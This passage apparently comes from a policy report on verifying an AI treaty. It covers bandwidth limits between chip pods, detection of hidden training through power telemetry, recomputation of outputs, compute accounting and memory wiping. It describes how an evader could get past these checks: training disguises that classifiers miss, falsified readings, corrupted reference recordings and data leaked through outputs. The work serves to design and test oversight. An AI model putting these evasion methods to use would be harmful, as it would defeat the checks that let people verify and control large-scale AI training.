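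The right bandwidth limit also depends on the size of the pod. A pod with an eighth as many chips handles an eighth as much text but still sends a full-size update for the same model. Because it trains more slowly, it completes fewer steps while an update is in transit, so the copies of the model drift apart less. A limit of 1 Mbit/s is therefore looser for 16 chips than for 128, and the parties would have to lower it in proportion.

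### How low-communication training narrows the gap

The ratio of 1.5 million applies to training that exchanges uncompressed gradients after every step. DiLoCo and compression both reduce this traffic, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart assumed that each reduces it a hundredfold. A pod training Llama 3.1 405B would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, only about 150 times the bandwidth of inference. They proposed a limit of 1 megabit per second, about a hundredth of what the pod would need, which is meant to make training about a hundred times slower.

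Their assumptions still look reasonable. Covenant-72B's compression and infrequent exchanges together cut communication about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients, roughly a fifth of the reduction they assumed. But they assumed an exchange every 100 steps, and the original DiLoCo experiments used intervals of up to 1,000 steps. With an exchange every 1,000 steps and hundredfold compression, training would need only 15 times the bandwidth of inference. Nobody has shown that a large model learns well with both that interval and that much compression.

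Whether a fixed set would directly block DiLoCo, as claimed, depends on the speed allowed outside the pod. Ansari describes a proposal, developed from a US government request for comment, to limit communication outside a pod to less than 1 GB/s. That limit equals 8 Gbit/s, more than the 1 to 5 Gbit/s that Streaming DiLoCo needed in simulations. In Rahman's simulation of a 10^25 FLOP run, splitting the run across 16 sites connected at only 1 Gbit/s wastes 18% of their compute.

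Google's experiments show the same weakness on real hardware. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, chips at separate locations trained about as fast as chips in one place, while ordinary data parallelism became more than 10 to 20 times slower. Each exchange of data took less time than one training step, so the chips could keep computing during it. A bandwidth limit that made ordinary data parallelism useless could therefore have almost no effect on Decoupled DiLoCo.

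A much lower limit has more effect. When Rahman reduces the simulated connection speed from 100 to 10 Mbit/s, the cheapest setup for a 10^25 FLOP run grows from 34 sites to 3,082. He didn't simulate 1 Mbit/s, and he notes that DiLoCo can work at lower speeds if the sites compress their updates more and exchange them less often.

By a rough calculation, an update for the 100-billion-parameter model would be about 2.7 gigabytes at Covenant-72B's rate of compression and would take six hours to send at 1 Mbit/s. Four pods of 128 H100s would need about ten weeks to train the model on 2 trillion tokens if they never had to wait for updates, which is enough time for about 270 exchanges. The number could be as low as 70, because the combined update that comes back compresses less well and could be up to four times as large. DiLoCo's main experiment had 128 exchanges, though with a tiny model that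 had already been partly trained, and Covenant-72B's training had several thousand.

The suggested limit is therefore close to the most extreme that researchers have tested. It might make the model much worse, or it might require only a modest amount of extra compute. We can't tell which from published experiments, so a treaty's drafters shouldn't rely on the hundredfold slowdown.

The limit works much better against a developer who splits the model between pods, because the pods can't save up intermediate results for later as they can with updates. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an unusually narrow model that represents each token with 5,000 numbers. At 1 Mbit/s, only 12.5 tokens per second would get through. Even hundredfold compression would raise that only to 1,250, about a two-thousandth of the speed at which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

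Inspectors could also lower the limit, because text compresses well too. The 85 KB/s figure assumes 17 bits per token, but Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit is likely to be enough. A pod could then receive all its prompts at about 5 KB/s. They also suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. Models generate text more slowly than they process it, so even without compression a pod sends only about 17 KB/s of text. A tight limit on outgoing data would affect training most, since every pod has to send its own updates. Inspectors would still have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved, and at some point it would interfere with inference.

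### Why reinforcement learning is harder to stop

In pretraining, every site has to share the updates it computes for the model. Reinforcement learning splits the work between chips that run the model to produce rollouts and chips that compute gradients from the scored rollouts to update its parameters. The chips that produce rollouts send out text, as they would when serving customers, so any bandwidth limit that allows inference also allows rollouts.

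According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized example as of December 2025 was INTELLECT-2, for which Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. In the simplest arrangement, the chips that generate rollouts wait for the latest parameters before starting the next batch. INTELLECT-2 instead used asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which these chips continue with an older copy, often two to five updates behind, while the new one is being sent.

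The nodes that generated rollouts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model, partly because the software threw away many of the rollouts. It compared several attempts at the same problem and discarded them if they all got the same score, because the model couldn't learn anything from them.

With the same four-to-one division, one pod of 128 chips could do all the training for a run of 640 chips while the other four pods only generated rollouts, so no gradients would leave a pod. In a bigger run, several pods would have to share the training and exchange updates, but those pods would hold only a fifth of the chips.

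The limit would still slow the delivery of new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. A full copy of a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes about an hour and a half to send at 100 Mbit/s and six days at 1 Mbit/s. If developers could send only the changes, and compress them as much as Covenant-72B's updates, sending them would take about two hours at 1 Mbit/s. The rollouts would then come from a model several hours old. This probably matters less as tasks get longer, because a rollout that takes hours is using an old copy by the time it ends anyway.

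INTELLECT-2 shows that most of the computation can take place far from the chips that update the model. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning works under such a tight limit. Its nodes used ordinary internet connections, which are typically far faster than 1 Mbit/s, and it was a single run on a medium-sized model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that developers might come to spend most of their training compute on generating data, which a bandwidth limit would not prevent. Some developers, such as Cursor, are already moving that way.

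One safety researcher concluded in an informal analysis that bandwidth limits alone would hardly slow reinforcement learning. The main worry is that a state could generate rollouts on its declared chips and update the model on a much smaller number of hidden ones. The researcher thought that much stricter checks on declared chips could slow training substantially, perhaps by a year or more, but at first doubted that anyone could build them on short notice. In a later note, after more thought and discussions with others, the researcher called this feasible and expected prototypes of some checks within a few months. The note didn't change the conclusion that a bandwidth limit is too weak by itself.

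### Limits as one part of a scheme

Defenders of bandwidth limits can accept most of this. Scher and Thiergart present the limits as one of several ways to build confidence that a data center isn't doing a large training run. They expect that sending gradients will still take more bandwidth than sending text, though they think the parties would have to adjust the limit over time. Even an imperfect limit would force a violator to use less efficient methods, and possibly techniques that nobody has tested at scale.

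Slow links would also make other checks easier. A pod limited to 1 Mbit/s can send at most 11 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory card, compared with 270 terabytes over a 25 Gbit/s link. Inspectors could keep a full record of the traffic over the slow links, then use recomputation to test whether a sample of the outputs came from the declared model. Recomputation can catch rollouts from a secretly updated model, which a bandwidth limit cannot detect, while the limit would reduce how much unexplained data could get past the inspectors.

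A bandwidth limit works only if the slow link is the pod's only connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals, in case someone has hidden a transmitter inside. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could be enough to connect pods that are supposed to be separate, so a violator would not have to tamper with every chip. They also expect better decentralized training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens location checks or licenses for chips.

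A state could also remove the equipment and openly leave the treaty. The external version is easy to remove because the chips are unchanged, but cameras would reveal the removal within hours. The other parties would then have time to respond before a long training run finished.

### A test on real hardware

Nobody has published a test of inference and low-communication training under the same bandwidth limits on the same machines. Researchers could set up four pods of 128 chips in an existing data center and put limiters between them. They would try a series of limits, from 10 Gbit/s down to about 50 kilobits per second, and do three things at each:

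1. Serve realistic traffic, including long documents and images, and measure how many requests the pods can handle.
2. Pretrain a model with the best low-communication methods available, and measure how much longer it takes to match a run without limits.
3. Improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, using one pod for the updates and three for rollouts, and measure how much it improves per day.

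The people doing the training should be free to choose their own methods and try to beat the limit, because a treaty would face opponents who do the same. A separate team should look for ways to get extra data past the limiters.

The pretraining runs could be fairly short. Without bandwidth limits, four pods would need about 16 hours to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. If researchers stopped every run at ten times that length, none would last more than a week. They would then have to repeat the most successful runs with larger models and more text, since a longer run leaves time for more exchanges.

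The limits would pass if, at some setting, the pods kept at least 90% of their normal inference capacity while both kinds of training became a hundred times slower. If only pretraining became that slow, bandwidth limits could still help prevent entirely new models, but inspectors would need another way to stop people from improving existing ones. If low-communication pretraining continued at a tenth of its normal speed or better, a violator could make up for the limit with more chips or more time. The treaty would then have to rely on checking what the chips compute.

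## Whether monitoring can tell inference from training on declared chips

If a treaty allows inference but forbids training, inspectors have to check that chips declared for inference at known data centers aren't training a model. Researchers have built and tested several tools for this since 2025. If the treaty also limits inference, inspectors have to measure how much of it takes place. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, but inspectors would need counts they can trust.

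### How training shows up in a chip's power use

Workload classification means using power draw or other signals to tell whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. The chip also updates the model's parameters at the end of every training step. This update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power each time.

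How hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell inference from training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 non-training set-ups on one chip. In 101 of them, such as reading a long prompt, the chip did about as much arithmetic per byte moved as it does in training. Classifiers therefore look mainly at how the chip's telemetry changes over time.

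Rahman and Tajdari consider energy the hardest signal to fake, because computing gradients always takes energy. But training uses about three times as much energy as inference only when both process the same number of tokens. A chip that trains on a million tokens uses about as much energy as one that runs the same model on three million, so an inspector who relies on total energy also has to know how many tokens the chip processed.

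### Two tests of workload classification

Rahman, who also simulated the split training runs, and Tajdari recorded telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips report about their own operation. They took nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings contain no prompts, training data or parameters.

Their collection has 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. They then built a classifier that works on 30 seconds of readings at a time.

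On runs that Rahman and Tajdari had kept out of its training data, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. These figures include disguised runs, but mostly of kinds that the classifier had examples of. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they sorted the disguises into 20 families and left one family at a time out of the training data. Detection of the missing family averaged 92.2%. It was 100% for nine families and only 42.6% for the hardest, which they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Once they added examples of a family to the training data, the classifier caught all of that family.

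An evader will choose the best disguise, so the 42.6% figure matters more to a treaty than the average. A government that invents a new disguise in secret also won't supply examples of it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 from outside the chip, with a probe clamped around its power cable. They took about 10 million readings per second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing, and another 680 of training under four kinds of disguise.

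Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models missing from its training data. It caught at least 99% of three of the four disguises when each was unfamiliar, but only 48–88% of the fourth, which resembles the hardest one in the telemetry study. (Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the telemetry study's average for unfamiliar disguises. The correct figure is 92.2%.)

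They then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters, and detection of the fourth disguise rose to at least 98%. They wrote the rule for that disguise, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against other disguises. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to tune it.

The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make disguise uneconomic for frontier models. This is reasonable in a market where competitors would overtake the slow developer, but less reassuring under a strict treaty. A group of 128 H100s that needed seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP would need between ten months and two years with these slowdowns, and Rahman estimates that a secret run stays worthwhile for about two years. A bigger drawback for an evader is that the disguise that is hardest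 to detect works only with a light form of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model, which can improve an existing model but is a poor way to create a new one.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify workloads from signals like power use if the adversary were a state. The two experiments are more encouraging, but they are small. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips together, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested one. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings also cover only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers.

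### Readings that the operator controls

Software on the operator's own computers collects the telemetry. An operator who controls that software could report false numbers, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their results depend on:

1. The monitor reads the values through a path that the operator can't alter.
2. The hardware signs each reading, so that nobody can substitute an old or invented one.
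3. The computer runs only an approved version of the monitoring software.

Today's chips don't offer protections of this kind that would hold against a government. An external probe avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspectors, but they then need physical access to the chips, probably a continuous presence at the site, and a way to protect the probe.

A chip's own power readings and a meter at the wall socket can check each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on one desktop computer. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer added 68 to 80 watts to what the chip reported. Under four families of disguise it added 180 to 230 watts, because the disguises gave the main processor a lot to do, and only the wall meter detected this extra power.

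### False alarms among honest chips

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 chips running inference as declared. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier flags about 3,060 of them from a single 30-second reading. If another 100 chips are secretly running training without a disguise, it flags about 99 of those, so only one flag in 32 is real. If the training uses the disguise that is hardest to detect, one flag in 73 is real.

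Repeated readings would solve this if every error were random. Inspectors get 120 readings from each chip in an hour. A chip running inference would be flagged about four times, and a chip running training with the hardest disguise to detect would be flagged about 51 times. If inspectors investigated only chips with at least 20 flags in an hour, they would expect less than one false alarm a year among all 100,000 chips and would miss almost no training.

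But some mistakes have causes that persist. If 3,060 of the chips run an honest job that resembles training, the classifier will flag the same 3,060 chips every time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found an extreme case when he tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings from the same model of chip. The version trained with examples of disguises flagged every recording of honest prompt reading as training. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one form of hidden training. Taking more readings for a year would have repeated both mistakes.

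Repeating the test therefore removes random errors but not systematic ones, whether they are false alarms or missed training. To clear a chip that the test keeps flagging, inspectors need a second test that fails for different reasons.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson's own method tests whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, which is a narrower question than whether it is training. His detector learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what disguises an evader might use, and an evader has to imitate one particular job closely.

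Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from one H200 running a very small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, under five kinds of disguise. He also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

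The false-alarm figure is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur during real inference, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 an hour.

Kimpson found that if inspectors forget to record a declared activity, such a monitor usually raises constant alarms whenever the chip performs it, so they notice the mistake. Other errors give no warning. The monitor's alarm threshold is set using separate recordings from those used for the detector itself, and in one test the threshold recordings included idle periods while the detector's did not. Idling then looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the level of training. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on honest work, so an inspector would have thought everything was fine.

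An operator could spoil the reference recordings on purpose, with the same result. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control the recording sessions and test the monitor by running training they know about. In his test, the working monitor flagged all of the known training and the blind one flagged 0.17% of it. But the known training has to resemble what an evader would do, because a partly blinded monitor can still flag obvious training.

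The recordings also have to cover several days. With a short reference recording from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days. A large company runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record all of them. Kimpson didn't test the method under those conditions. The disguises he tested didn't adapt to the detector, and he left out the kind that worked best in the two earlier studies.

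An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause could be a scientific calculation or a mistake in the paperwork. Kimpson compares the alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but is not proof by itself.

### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

In recomputation, verifiers rerun a sample of recorded inputs on the declared model and check that it produces the recorded outputs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a version of this to stop thieves from smuggling a model's parameters out through its answers. It has three steps:

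1. The server records every input and output, together with the exact version of the model and code and the random seed.
2. A separate, isolated server reruns a random subset with a trusted copy of the model.
3. People investigate when the two sets of outputs differ by more than a set amount.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then picks one at random. With the random seed, the verifier can repeat the same pick. The operator must also be unable to predict which outputs the verifier will check.

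If 1% of a server's answers came from another model and verifiers could recognize every one, a random sample of 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). But even honest answers don't always match when the model is rerun. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured this on four models with 250 honest answers each. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so a rule that treated any difference as a violation would flag nearly every honest server.

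They therefore look at how close the choice was. Among the closest calls, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed. When the chosen token was well ahead, fewer than 0.1% did, so a difference there is suspicious. After each answer, the verifier updates a running score by multiplying it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is the highest plausible rate of such answers from an honest server, and λ sets how much each answer changes the score. The score starts at 1. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies it by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If 10% of an honest server's answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half the answers were suspicious, it would typically pass 200 after ten or eleven answers.

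By a theorem in probability, an honest server has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching a score of 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating q. If inspectors monitored 12,500 servers with eight chips each, they could expect at most 125 false alarms over the whole life of the treaty, far fewer than the power classifier would produce in its first 30 seconds.

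This guarantee depends on the honest error rate staying the same. New software, different hardware or a different mix of prompts would require a new calibration, which would give the operator another chance to corrupt the reference. In the experiments, the median number of answers needed to catch a less informed simulated thief ranged from 6 to 14, depending on the model. A better-informed thief who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token sometimes went undetected for all 250 answers. Because the experiments simulated data leaks, they don't show how quickly the test would detect a slightly retrained model.

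Future chips could reduce the need for rerunning by issuing certificates. Baker and colleagues describe a certificate as a signed record, produced by the hardware, that a certain model gave a certain output for a certain input. Developers have already published a limited version. For a treaty, the chip would also have to issue a certificate for everything it does, so that the owner couldn't leave anything out.

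### Accounting for a chip's time

Recomputation can show that the recorded answers are genuine. It can't show that the chips did nothing else between answers. Compute accounting is meant to close this gap:

1. The operator keeps a register of every job, including which chips ran it and for how long.
2. The verifier reruns a sample of the jobs and measures how much chip time they really need.
3. The verifier adds up the confirmed chip time and subtracts it from the total available.
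4. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the data center passes.

Counting time is safer than counting operations, because chips run far below their rated speed during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% of that speed, so a register of operations would leave at least four fifths of a chip's theoretical capacity unexplained even if the owner were honest.

How small the remainder must be depends on the treaty's limit and the size of the data center. The table gives the share of a year's chip time that one forbidden run would need if the chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

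| Size of the run (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 10^24 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |

A verifier who could account for 95% of the computation on 10,000 chips would rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP but could still miss six runs at the compute limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The problem gets worse as data centers grow, because the same unexplained percentage amounts to more computation. Limiting the links between groups of chips helps, because an evader has trouble combining unexplained minutes on thousands of separate machines.

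The register could come from dedicated hardware instead of the operator's software. Ansari's survey of hardware governance describes a proposal for a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip that would count the chip's operations and prevent anyone from counting the same work twice. He rates the proposal as needing further research and development, which on his scale means roughly five to ten years. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible. Scher and Thiergart suggest an add-on processor of this kind for existing chips.

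### Checking and wiping the memory

A verifier can also ask what a chip has in its memory. A chip that serves one declared model needs space for that model and for its current conversations. A model in secret training needs space as well, and the verifier can try to leave none:

1. The verifier sends the server a seed. The server uses it to generate random-looking data and fills its spare memory with them.
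2. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for small pieces of these data. Generating them takes a while, so only a server that has really stored them can answer quickly.
3. The verifier generates the same pieces from the seed and compares.

To wipe a server, the verifier makes it fill almost its entire memory in this way, which overwrites whatever was there. The operator then reloads the declared model from an approved copy. The check has to be very precise, because a small model of one gigabyte would fit into 0.005% of the memory of a hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each.

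*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents prototypes of related checks for chips whose own reports can't be trusted. A remote computer sends the chip a fresh puzzle and times the reply. Some puzzles keep thousands of the chip's processing units busy at once, some consist of steps that must be done in order, and some use the circuits that multiply matrices in AI work. A fourth kind tests whether data are in the chip's fast memory. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy with something else or keeps the data elsewhere.

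Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators rather than proof. Running the puzzles takes time away from serving customers, and some of them also use considerable power and produce heat. The prototypes show that timing is informative, but they don't show that a verifier could use it to account for 99.99% of a server's memory.

### Estimates of what would be enough

The safety researcher who found bandwidth limits too weak by themselves has also estimated what would make them strong enough. Any one of three additions would probably make large-scale training impractical with today's algorithms:

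- Verifiers account for more than 95% of the computation on the declared chips.
- They wipe the memory every few minutes.
- They reduce the hidden capacity of the outputs, meaning the share that could carry unexplained data, to below 0.01%.

The 95% comes from a guess that a state might keep about 5% of its chips secret anyway, so another 5% of hidden work on declared chips would add little. Frequent wipes would stop an evader from updating a model on the declared chips. At 100 kilobytes per second, a small model of three gigabytes takes more than eight hours to arrive, so a wipe every few minutes would delete it well before the transfer finished. The last figure concerns reinforcement learning, which must send rollouts back to the training chips. If only one part in 10,000 of the output could carry rollouts, too few would arrive.

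These are one person's estimates after about a week of work, and nobody has tested them. The goal is also only to slow large-scale training considerably. The table of chip time shows that accounting for 95% of the work would not enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at a large data center.

The experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues can be roughly compared with the target for hidden capacity in outputs. On one model, a leak of 0.03 bits per token went unnoticed for 250 answers. Each token takes about 17 bits, so the leak was nearly 0.2% of the output, almost twenty times the target. That is below the 1% the researcher assumed for existing prototypes but still too high, though a longer test might have caught the leak. The researcher also warned that better training algorithms could get around all three measures.

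### Metering inference

Enforcing a treaty limit on inference requires measuring how much of it happens. This is easy when companies cooperate. In his September 2026 survey of inference governance, Ansari rates two kinds of metering as deployable now, counting the tokens in each request and separately counting the tokens a model uses for reasoning. All four providers he examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already report these numbers. He rates metering the power each request uses as speculative, because no provider offers it. Mathematical proofs that can confirm a given model produced a given answer while keeping the model secret still need years of research.

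As with his other ratings, "deployable" refers to the technology and doesn't mean that the numbers would hold up against a state that wants to falsify them. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

Caparelli Piochi wants providers to declare inference budgets that apply to each call, and auditors would check these budgets against signed technical specifications and detailed logs. The budgets would not cap a user's total computation, because a user can make as many calls as they can pay for. A thousand calls with 10,000 tokens each use as much computation as one call with 10 million, and repeated sampling and agents both use many calls. To limit the total, a budget would have to apply to each customer over a period of time, and the provider would have to notice when one customer uses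 several accounts.

A treaty to limit inference by states would do better to start from chip time. Once verifiers have confirmed how many chips a data center has and what they spend their time on, they know the most inference it could have run, even if the operator lies about tokens. The crudest version is a cap on the number of chips. Chip time is hard to fake, but measuring it can't distinguish a million ordinary conversations from a few thousand intense attempts at one dangerous problem. To tell these apart, inspectors would have to look at what the model was doing.

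Meter readings also can't show whether a developer will later train a model on the output. Clusters small enough to be exempt from registration would have no meter.

### Keeping users and models confidential

The stronger checks need more access. Power readings taken once a second reveal very little about what a chip is working on. Faster readings may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals to work out a model's design and parameters. An inspector could therefore use a probe for espionage, so the parties would have to agree on how fast it may sample and who may see the recordings.

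Recomputation is the most intrusive check, because the verifier needs the model, the users' prompts and the answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak anything, though they call this "a tall order". Sealed areas inside a chip, which keep data hidden even from the machine's owner, could help. But Monfared and colleagues point to cheap attacks that have already broken Nvidia's version, and Nvidia doesn't claim its version resists advanced physical attacks.

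Privacy rules also conflict with keeping records. According to Ansari's September survey, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of storage. Verifiers can't recompute an answer if nobody kept the prompt. They could check such answers inside the data center within minutes and then delete them, but customers would have to accept that an inspector's machine sometimes processes their data. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is much less developed than the technology.

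### A trial against a real opponent

All of these methods need a sensor on the chip, a record of its work or a reply from it, so they don't work on undeclared chips. For declared chips, the main weakness in the evidence is that the same researchers designed both the disguise and the detector. A better trial would use separate teams. A company or government could provide 1,000 chips that serve real customers with several models. One team would control all the software, know exactly how the monitoring works and try to improve a model in secret. The other would monitor the chips with telemetry, power probes, recomputation, memory checks and accounting combined. The first team should also have a few dozen chips that the monitoring team can't see, because a state might well have some.

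The organizers would choose at random when hidden training takes place, so that the monitoring team couldn't predict it. They should measure how many FLOP of useful training the evaders complete before an alarm leads to an investigation, how much the hidden model improves, and how much the monitoring reduces ordinary service. They should also switch off each monitoring method in turn to see whether the methods miss the same attempts.

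The trial would have to be fairly long. The system would have to catch 59 attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more data. An acceptable rate might be one per 100 chip-years, which would mean about 1,000 investigations a year for 100,000 chips. Demonstrating that rate would require running 1,000 chips as declared for about 110 days without a single false alarm.

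If the evaders never got beyond about 10^22 FLOP, a treaty could let declared data centers keep running under this kind of monitoring. If they regularly passed 10^23, the monitoring could still help enforce a treaty with a high limit, but not the post-training limit in MIRI's draft. The parties to a strict treaty would then have to move inference to chips unsuited to training, or switch off many existing chips.
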